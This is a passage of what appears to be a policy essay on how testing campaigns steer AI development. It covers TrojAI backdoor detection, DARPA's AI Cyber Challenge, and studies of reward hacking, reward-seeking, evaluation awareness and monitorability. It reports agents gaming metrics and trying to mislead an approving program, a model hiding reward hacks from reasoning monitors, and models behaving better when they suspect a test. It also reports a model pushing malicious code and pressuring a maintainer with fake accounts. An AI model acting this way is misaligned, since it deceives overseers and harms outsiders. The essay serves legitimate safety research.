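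The new arrangement also lacks a neutral scorer, the role NIST played for DARPA. Under the order, the NSA's director helps set the threshold and decides which models have reached it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside could catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors because they do not depend on money from the developers. Using them would take extra time, but they already have the secure buildings and technical staff.

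Shared data and meetings have become less important in frontier testing. CAISI collects feedback from government experts through a task force, but developers do not meet after the tests to compare methods the way MUC's participants did. Because the centre no longer publishes its findings, a company can learn little from the tests of its competitors' models.

Sponsor funding has lost the most influence. CAISSI's annual budget is smaller than a single $13 million award that DARPA gave BBN during GALE, even before adjusting for inflation.

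### TrojAI: looking for hidden behaviour

IARPA announced its TrojAI programme in 2019 and started it in 2020. A trojan, or backdoor, is behaviour that someone has hidden in an AI model and that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. For example, a model that detects malicious network traffic might work normally but let an attack through if the attacker adds a particular pattern of bytes. Ordinary testing will probably miss this, because the tester does not know the trigger. IARPA wanted programs that could inspect a finished model and estimate the probability that it contained a trojan.

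*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes an evaluation that closely followed the common task method. NIST and other evaluators trained 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. For most rounds, they divided the models into three sets. They published the first for training, scored the teams on the second, and used the third to check whether teams had fitted their detectors to the second. Teams could submit an entry roughly every 12 hours. They had to submit programs instead of answers, and NIST ran these on a machine without internet access, so the teams could not inspect the test models by hand.

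The first main metric was cross-entropy. For each model, it equals

−ln(p)

where p is the probability that the detector gave to the correct answer. The score is the average over all the models, and lower is better. Suppose a detector is right about nine models out of ten and is always 99.9% sure. Its score is (9 × 0.001 + 6.908) / 10 = 0.69, the same as that of a program that answers "50%" every time. If the team caps the detector's confidence at 90%, the score improves to about 0.33, although the detector is no better at telling trojaned models from clean ones.

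Teams quickly learned to cap their probabilities, and Reese and colleagues report that they spent significant time on such adjustments. IARPA eventually changed the main metric to the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen trojaned model as more likely to be trojaned than a randomly chosen clean one. AUC depends only on how a detector ranks the models, so capping the probabilities no longer helped. The episode shows that a metric can still directly redirect a funded team's work, including towards something the sponsor doesn't want.

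The teams settled on two main approaches, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the numbers that make up a model. It is fast and works best on small models. One team's version had an AUC of 0.99 in a round on malware detectors but only 0.75 in a round on models that locate objects in pictures. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that would set off the hidden behaviour. It needs far more computing power, but it did better as the models grew.

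As in Babel, IARPA made the task harder by withholding training material. Teams got 1,104 training models for an image round in August 2020 but only 11 for a round on language models in October 2024. Most teams adapted their methods to scarce examples, but their detectors easily overfitted, relying on peculiarities of one round and working less well elsewhere. Many detectors were very sensitive to details such as how fast and how long the evaluators had trained the models.

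A later check by the evaluators showed that a perfect score could mean little. In one 2024 round, they had included a trojaned language model only if its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. Four teams scored an AUC of 1.0 on this test, which contained just 12 models. When the evaluators ran the same detectors on models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst was roughly as good as random guessing. A similar change had made little difference in an earlier round on question answering. An attacker who can try many times doesn't need a trigger that always works, so the 2024 test had left out a realistic threat.

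In the second phase, from 2022, IARPA also wanted teams to remove trojans without damaging the model. For language models, the evaluators calculated

fidelity = ((A₀ − A₁) / A₀) × (M₁ / M₀)

where A₀ and A₁ are the trigger's success rates before and after the repair, and M₀ and M₁ are the model's scores on a test of general knowledge. If a repair cuts the success rate from 90% to 30% and the test score from 60 to 54, its fidelity is (60/90) × (54/60) = 0.60. Multiplying the two parts means that a team gains nothing by wrecking the model to get rid of the trojan. The best entry on one leaderboard for language models reached 0.52, compared with 0.45 for NIST's own example entry. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem.

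TrojAI is good evidence that a sponsor can still direct the teams it pays. The teams did the extensive new work required each time IARPA moved to another kind of model. The programme seems to have had less influence on anyone else. Outside researchers participated less than IARPA had hoped. The final report's discussion of commercial impact warns companies about trojans but names no company that changed its practices. Its authors, who include IARPA's programme manager and the funded teams, would have had good reason to mention one.

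### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA used prizes in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. Seven of the 42 entrants reached the final, and DARPA gave each finalist $2 million. The top three then won another $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account in *SoK*, based on the finalists' code and the organisers' records. Several of these researchers had competed, some in the winning team. In the final, the systems worked on their own for about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for commercial language models. The scored projects contained 63 vulnerabilities. The organisers had written most of these so that the language models could not have seen them in training.

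| What a system submitted | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that triggers the flaw, as proof that it exists | 1 to 2 |
| A repair that leaves the software working | 3 to 6 |
| A verdict on whether another tool's warning is correct | 0.5 to 1 |
| A grouping of these findings under one flaw | −7 to 7 |

An immediate submission earned full points and a last-minute one half. A multiplier also lowered a team's points on a project if many of its submissions were wrong. Zhang and colleagues give a reduction of 6% for a team with 50% accuracy and 13% for one with 40%. Those figures fit the formula

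multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of submissions that were correct. At 90% accuracy the reduction is only 0.01%, so a team could afford a few mistakes but not a flood of guesses.

These rules shaped the systems. Because duplicate proofs did not count against a team's accuracy, every team submitted proofs as soon as it had them. Wrong repairs did count against it, so the three teams whose systems could repair a suspected flaw without first proving that it existed held such repairs back, in one case until 30 minutes before the deadline. DARPA also changed its rules between the semifinal and the final. In the semifinal, a team needed its own proof of a flaw to get credit for repairing it, which put systems that were good at repair but poor at discovery at a disadvantage. In the final, DARPA tested each repair against the proofs from all the teams.

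A repair was worth three times as much as a proof, so a system that mainly found flaws could not win. The entry from team 42-b3yond-6ug earned 70.1 points for proofs, second only to the winner's 79.6. But it lost most of its repair points because of a bug in how it submitted repairs, and it finished sixth.

Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, followed by Trail of Bits with 219.4 and Theori with 210.7. Theori was ahead of Trail of Bits until the accuracy penalty took away 16.3 of its points because fewer than a third of its repairs were correct. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the winner and the rest to stability. Three systems had severe problems and largely stopped scoring partway through, two of them probably because one project needed about a terabyte of disk space. The ranking is therefore better evidence of which team built the most robust software than of which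 had the best methods for finding flaws.

Scoring had caused a stranger problem in DARPA's previous contest of this kind, the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014–16. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) cites a competitor's simulation in which an entry that did nothing would have come third. Such an entry would have scored zero in the AI Cyber Challenge.

Finalists had to publish their code, and DARPA helped them turn their systems into products, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), a description of the winning system. That should help the methods spread, as shared data and workshops did in speech research. How much of the capability DARPA created is less clear. The systems relied on commercial language models that were rapidly improving at programming, and AI companies had strong commercial reasons to improve them further. DARPA influenced the software that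 teams built around the models, but probably not the models themselves.

The contest also shows that sponsors can both want and fear a capability. A program that finds flaws so that people can repair them can also find them for attackers. DARPA paid teams to improve an ability that the NSA now measures as a possible threat.

### Decisions that followed a safety test

In September 2026, OpenAI's own safety testing stopped the release of a frontier model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. According to a Reuters story at the time, The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

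OpenAI wrote the standard and decided that its model had failed it. In this case it was stricter with itself than DARPA was with BBN when BBN missed some of its GALE targets. But outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short, or whether OpenAI would have shelved a model with a bigger commercial advantage. They also cannot tell whether OpenAI changed how it trains models or waited for a better one. A change in training would be a much stronger case of steering than waiting would.

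Some companies also commit to thresholds in advance. Anthropic's safety policy requires stricter safeguards for models with certain dangerous abilities. In May 2025 the company introduced such safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people trying to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A threshold like this resembles a go/no-go target, except that the company being tested can rewrite it. In this case, the company improved the protection around the model rather than deciding to build one without the ability.

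Government tests have led to smaller changes. NIST credits its agreements with "driving voluntary product improvements". In 2025, for example, OpenAI said that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer. The flaws could have let an attacker take over the computer that the agent was using, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. This is good evidence that outside testers can find problems that a developer missed. But the test didn't change the company's direction, since OpenAI was already building agents and kept building them.

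It is much harder to find a case in which a company cancelled or redesigned a model because of a government test result. Such cases may exist but remain secret, since the government tests unreleased models and companies have little reason to advertise a failure. If officials want to claim that their tests influence development, they could at least publish a count of the models that developers changed or delayed after testing.

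### Substitutes for grants

Control over market access would probably be the strongest replacement for the sponsor's money. A developer that had to pass a test before selling a model would have at least as much reason to prepare for it as a GALE contractor had. The American order does not give agencies the power to impose such a requirement. The EU's law comes closer, but it mostly requires developers to test for serious risks and reduce them, and does not set a score that every model must reach. It should lead to more testing, while leaving developers considerable say over which tests are used.

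Governments can influence AI developers through procurement. Reese and colleagues recommend that an expert team or a certification body test AI models before anyone uses them in critical systems, and agencies could make this a condition of purchase. FedRAMP, the US procedure for approving cloud services for government use, is a precedent. The Federation of American Scientists wants to copy its division of labour, in which outside assessors do the testing and officials make the final decision. But a company can sell the government a specially prepared version and leave its other products unchanged. Procurement also has little effect on a developer that does not need government customers.

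Liability could make test results matter even where companies don't need a licence. If evaluators told a company about a serious flaw and the company ignored it, anyone the flaw later harmed could use the warning in court. That would give companies a good reason to repair flaws, but also a reason not to volunteer for testing, so liability might work badly alongside a voluntary scheme.

Publicity costs much less. ABC News compares AI testing with car testing, in which the US road safety agency crashes cars into walls and publishes the results. Car makers can expect buyers to look at those results. Buyers of AI systems cannot compare models on a classified benchmark or on reports that CAISI has stopped releasing. Some secrecy is justified, because details of a dangerous ability could help someone misuse it, and developers can easily train for a published test. But evaluators can publish scores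 without publishing the test, as NIST did throughout TrojAI by keeping a public leaderboard and withholding the test models.

### Whether voluntary testing can do more than keep records

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark argued that governments should build their own capacity to measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society, instead of depending on the companies for information. On this view, testing is worthwhile even if it never changes a company's plans, because officials who understand the technology can write better rules and notice problems earlier. CAISI's access to unreleased models without safeguards is valuable for this purpose, since few outsiders could get such access.

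The opposing case is that a voluntary test only records what companies have already chosen to do, because they decide whether to take part and what to change afterwards. A company that expects a bad result can stay away, so high participation could just mean that the tests are not very demanding. In September 2026 Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and ABC News reported in November that his administration had not explained how it would monitor them.

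The older campaigns suggest that this objection is overstated. City University rebuilt its Okapi search system after the first TREC, though nobody forced it to. Volunteers changed what they built when they learned from a test how to get something they already wanted, such as better search results.

AI companies also want some of what safety evaluators can offer. No company wants strangers taking over its customers' computers, so OpenAI repaired the flaws in ChatGPT Agent quickly. Voluntary tests are likely to work much less well when evaluators are worried about an ability that customers pay for. If the NSA finds that a model is very good at breaking into computer networks, the developer can add safeguards and restrict who may use it. But the developer has little commercial reason to make its next model worse at finding flaws in software, because programmers want that skill too.

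## Experiments on what happens when models are trained toward a measured behaviour

In the DARPA campaigns, people did most of the adapting. They read the rules, studied the last round's scores and changed their programs. Researchers automated part of this when they tuned translation systems to BLEU, but those systems had no information about who was scoring them or why. Large language models learn from text that includes accounts of AI tests. Developers then train them further with reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's output and the training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. A model trained this way may learn the behaviour the sponsor wants or something else that earns the same score.

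### Ten failures that fell

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could find ways to train bad behaviour out of other models. They built the agents from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and chose ten failures that existing benchmarks could measure. These included sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception, revealing private information, and complying with harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards.

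Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, wrote a training program and ran it for about 30 minutes on a small open model. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks, and the agent tried again. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the training had achieved:

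closed fraction = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If a model's score rises from 0.40 to 0.70, it has closed 0.30/0.60 = 0.50 of the gap to 1.00. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, so an agent could not succeed by improving some benchmarks and neglecting another. For example, fractions of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 have an ordinary average of 0.5 and a geometric mean of 0.49, while fractions of 0.9, 0.6 and 0 have the same ordinary average but a geometric mean of 0. The evaluators also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

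Chen and colleagues withheld one benchmark for each failure, as NIST had done with its test data. On all ten, models trained with the agents' top-ranked method did better than the untrained model. The methods selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In almost every comparison, the trained models also behaved better in Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through difficult simulated conversations. But when the agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

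This is good evidence that training toward a set of safety scores can reduce a known failure, at least in small models. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements survive the long reinforcement learning on other tasks that commercial models usually go through.

In a separate experiment, an agent built from Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. That version needed only about 2,400 training examples. But here the agent was trying to raise the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent check.

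Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures and gave each of them up to eight hours. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which must have been lucky. The comparison is therefore better evidence of the value of frequent scoring than of who has better ideas. In the older campaigns, SRI also gained the advantage of frequent scoring when it switched to FASTUS.

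The agents also settled on similar methods, much as researchers did at MUC. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained a model on its own corrected answers. For power seeking, 95% trained a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

A monitoring program, built from the same model as the agents, flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 cases an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to get a better score by chance. In 10 it had imitated a benchmark's format in the training data, and in 8 it had tried to mislead the program that approved its plans. Some cases involved more than one of these. None of the 39 was among the methods the study reported, but the monitor may have missed others.

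### Research that is hard to score

Much safety research has no benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents could produce convincing research with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. This could happen even if the agents weren't trying to sabotage anything, as long as important tasks lacked clear criteria and people had trouble checking the results. A developer would then wrongly believe that its next model was safe.

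In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton studied one task of this kind, judging which of two research proposals is better. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals and asked ten safety researchers to rate them from 1 to 5. At first, researchers who rated the same proposals separately agreed on the better one only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% after the researchers discussed their ratings in pairs and the team counted only ratings given with strong confidence. The final test kept 92 pairs with a clear difference in ratings, and Baig and colleagues estimate human agreement on these at 77%.

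The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time. Every other model scored within the range expected from guessing, which is about 40% to 60% for 92 pairs. Models also tended to favour a proposal that closely answered the question in the prompt, despite instructions not to. When the team removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

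A commenter on the online announcement of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and the models could not search the web. With more time, both might do better. The test also measures agreement with a few researchers' opinions, and nobody knows which proposals would have led to useful results. Still, the contrast with the ten failures is large. Agents could improve a score they received every few hours, but most models could not tell which project experienced researchers would rather pursue.

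Even a measurable task can go wrong in ways that take work to notice. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes projects at Arcadia Impact, which has been analysing the logs of its automated research. In one run, a researcher who knew the task well missed that an agent had spent part of its time gaming the metric. In another, the agents reached the top of the scale almost at once, so they could no longer use the metric to guide their work.

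Laboratories will probably put more effort into problems that are easy to score, because agents can make measurable progress on them cheaply. Chen and colleagues estimated that an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid researchers. In an earlier project, Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, agents spent 800 hours and about $18,000 on a problem with a single clear metric. They recovered 97% of the performance gap between a weaker baseline and a model trained on correct answers.

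The older campaigns had the same problem for the same reason. The MUC-6 committee dropped a test of word senses partly because volunteers could not agree on the answers, and the rest of the campaign moved towards shallow methods. At TREC, few groups entered the track that required experiments with real users. But none of the 2026 studies measured what safety researchers spend their time on, so the prediction rests mainly on that history. Automation could also have the opposite effect if laboratories let agents handle the measurable failures and moved their people to everything else.

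### A penalty on written reasoning

Developers can often learn what a model is doing by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that made this reasoning less informative. The run included a penalty for reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task. For example, a program might print the answers a checker expects without calculating them. The penalty accidentally covered the model's written reasoning as well as its solutions.

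According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the run, but features of the solutions that usually indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention also rose, from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who counted only the words related to hacking would have concluded that the model was improving.

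As a rough illustration, suppose the model hacked 1,000 tasks at the start and 1,260 at the end. The hacks it didn't mention in its reasoning would have risen from 112 to about 459, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 888 to 801. A monitor that read the reasoning carefully would still have caught most of the hacks, but it would have missed about four times as many as before.

In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop, though the evidence comes from one pair of small runs. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

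Och's procedure for machine translation also raised a score whether or not the translations got better. But anyone who knew both languages could still see what was wrong with a bad translation from a system tuned to BLEU. Google's penalty made the problem harder to see, and nothing in the DARPA campaigns really did the same. If a regulator rewarded companies for models whose reasoning contained fewer signs of bad intentions, it could lose one of its best ways of finding out what the models were doing.

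### Learning what the grader wants

A model can give the right output for the wrong reason. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, mention a program that was rewarded for reaching a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the program learned to run to the right. In training, this looked exactly like learning to find the coin.

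Højmark and colleagues wanted to know whether language models learn to please their grader in a similar way. Models normally get rewards for doing what users want, so trying to please the grader and trying to help the user produce the same behaviour. To separate the two motives, the researchers used extra training to make a model believe that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. They then checked whose wishes the model followed.

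They did this with four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), had predicted this, because finding out what the grader rewards is a reliable way to earn reward on almost any task. The result is useful evidence because it comes from a real training run at a leading company. But it was only one run, and released models also go through safety training, which might weaken the tendency.

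*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* offers a more general explanation of how training can spread a habit that nobody rewarded. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form,

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is 1 if an answer shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, z̄ is the share of answers that show it, w is the factor by which training multiplies an answer's probability, and w̄ is the average of w. Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the reader. The flattering answers are slightly better for other reasons, so training multiplies their probability by 1.2 and the probability of the other answers by 0.8. The covariance of w and z is 0.5 × 1.2 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.1, and w̄ is 1, so the share of flattering answers rises from 50% to 60% even though the grader never rewarded flattery.

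In a simulation with a fixed set of possible answers, the trait spread when it was positively correlated with answer quality and declined when the correlation was negative. The reward function was the same each time and never included the trait. The trait could not spread if no answer showed it at the start.

The variety of the training may also matter. If a model trains on 1,000 tasks of the same kind, a trick that works only on that kind can earn a reward every time. If it trains on ten tasks of each of 100 kinds, each such trick helps with only ten tasks, while working out what the grader rewards helps with all 1,000. *Physics of RL*, which analyses a toy mathematical model, hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In that model, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at first, as long as the training is varied enough.

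If this hypothesis holds for large models, designers of safety tests face a dilemma. Chen and colleagues found that agents needed several different benchmarks to produce a general improvement, but adding benchmarks could also make it more worthwhile for a model to learn about graders. Their training runs lasted about half an hour, which may have been too short for models to learn this, and nobody has yet shown how the two effects balance in longer runs.

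The older campaigns only resemble this. Competitors studied how they were scored. Teams in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, for instance, held back doubtful repairs because wrong ones were penalised. But these competitors knew they were adapting to the scoring rules and could explain it afterwards. Developers have to run experiments like Højmark's to find out whether a model has learned something similar.

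### When a model suspects a test

In December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its highest figure yet for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested.

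A model that considers the possibility may still behave as it otherwise would. The danger is that it behaves better when it suspects a test. Suppose a model breaks an important rule in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 10% when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of an evaluator's runs, the evaluator will see a violation rate of

0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10% = 1.4%

If the model suspects a test only 5% of the time in ordinary use, the real rate will be about 9.6%, nearly seven times the measured rate. If suspicion makes no difference to its behaviour, the two rates will be the same. An evaluator therefore cannot tell from a suspicious model's good score whether the risk is low or much higher.

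It would help to know how much the suspicion changes behaviour, but most published figures cover only how often it occurs.

| Model | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release Claude Opus 4.5 | Mentioned a possible test, AISI scenarios | 12.7–17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mentioned a possible test, AISI scenarios | 26.5–36.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Privately considered a possible test, Anthropic's behavioural tests | about 29% |
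| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Awareness shaped a choice, Anthropic's audits | 43% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, pre-release | Considered a possible test, one AISI test | 96% |

The scenarios and measures in the table differ too much to show a trend. The first two results come from *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), which placed models in a simulated AI laboratory. The Mythos Preview figure comes from the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, which adds that suspicion was most common in some of the most important tests, such as tests of whether a model resists being shut down.

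Anthropic's figure of 43% comes closest to measuring an effect. A program examined each transcript together with readings of the model's internal activity and judged whether awareness of a test had influenced a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were 32%, 35% and 36%. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the company says little about how the choices changed, or by how much. A model that suspected a test might have become more careful, or it might have treated a dangerous action as harmless because it didn't think the situation was real.

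In a serious incident in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during an AISI cybersecurity evaluation and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, though no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less when tested, but also said more often that they were being tested. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Since both organisations have unusually good access and still disagree, the test scores alone are unlikely to settle the question for anyone else.

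Evaluators can try to make tests more realistic. AISI built a tool that simulates a coding agent at work inside an AI company, and models considered the possibility of a test much less often than in ordinary Petri audits. In other work, however, AISI found that all the models it tested could reliably distinguish its scenarios from records of real use when asked, so a model that does not mention a test may still be able to recognise one. Developers can also avoid making the problem worse by rejecting any training method that increases evaluation awareness, as Chen and colleagues did in the experiment with the early version of Opus 4.8.

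The problem is especially serious for containment tests, which check whether a model stays within the limits of a restricted computing environment. One failure after release could do a lot of damage, so a low failure rate in testing is reassuring only if the model would behave the same way outside the test. Companies can also monitor models after release, but Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

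DARPA's organisers never had this problem, because a speech recogniser processed test sentences exactly as it processed any others. They only had to keep developers from seeing the test sentences in advance. Withholding the test data is not enough for a language model, which can behave differently when it detects that a situation looks like a test, even if it has never seen the questions.

### Safety scores that track capability

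Ren and colleagues argue in *Safetywashing* (2024) that some safety scores rise simply because models become more capable. They combined many models' results on ordinary capability benchmarks into one score per model, then calculated how strongly scores on each safety benchmark correlated with it. Many correlated strongly, so a company could present a general improvement in capability as progress on safety. Others did not, and on a test that penalises knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models tended to do worse.

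They measured this with a rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models have the same order on capability and safety, except that the top two swap places. Two of the differences are 1 and the rest are 0, so ρ is 1 − (6 × 2)/(5 × 24) = 0.90. Knowing how capable a model is would tell you nearly everything about its place in the safety ranking.

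A safety benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with capability. If more capable models make fewer false statements, people who rely on them are better off whatever the cause. The correlation also doesn't prove that capability produced the improvement, since companies that train the most capable models may also spend the most on safety training. But it does mean a sponsor cannot take credit for a rising score, because the score might have risen just as fast without any safety work.

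Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) broadened the criticism in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review of 210 safety benchmarks that found technical and conceptual weaknesses. They recommend that designers state what a benchmark can and cannot measure, express risks as probabilities, and use measurement theory to connect a score with the harm it is meant to represent. That would help with Ren's problem, because designers would have to explain why a higher score should mean less harm and not just a more capable model.

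The experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest a more direct remedy. They compared each model with itself before and after brief safety training, so differences in general capability between models could not explain the gains. However, their capability check was designed to catch losses, so a method that improved a safety score by making the model better at everything would have passed.

This parallels the older campaigns, where faster computers and more data raised scores and sponsors might have credited their programmes for the gains. But DARPA wanted accurate speech recognition and had little reason to mind if faster computers provided some of it. A safety sponsor usually wants protection that would not have arrived with the next model anyway, and has to design a comparison that can detect it. Cornell's researchers made a similar comparison for search by running seven versions of SMART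 on the same seven tests. A safety evaluator would need access to versions of a model from before and after its safety training, which developers rarely release.
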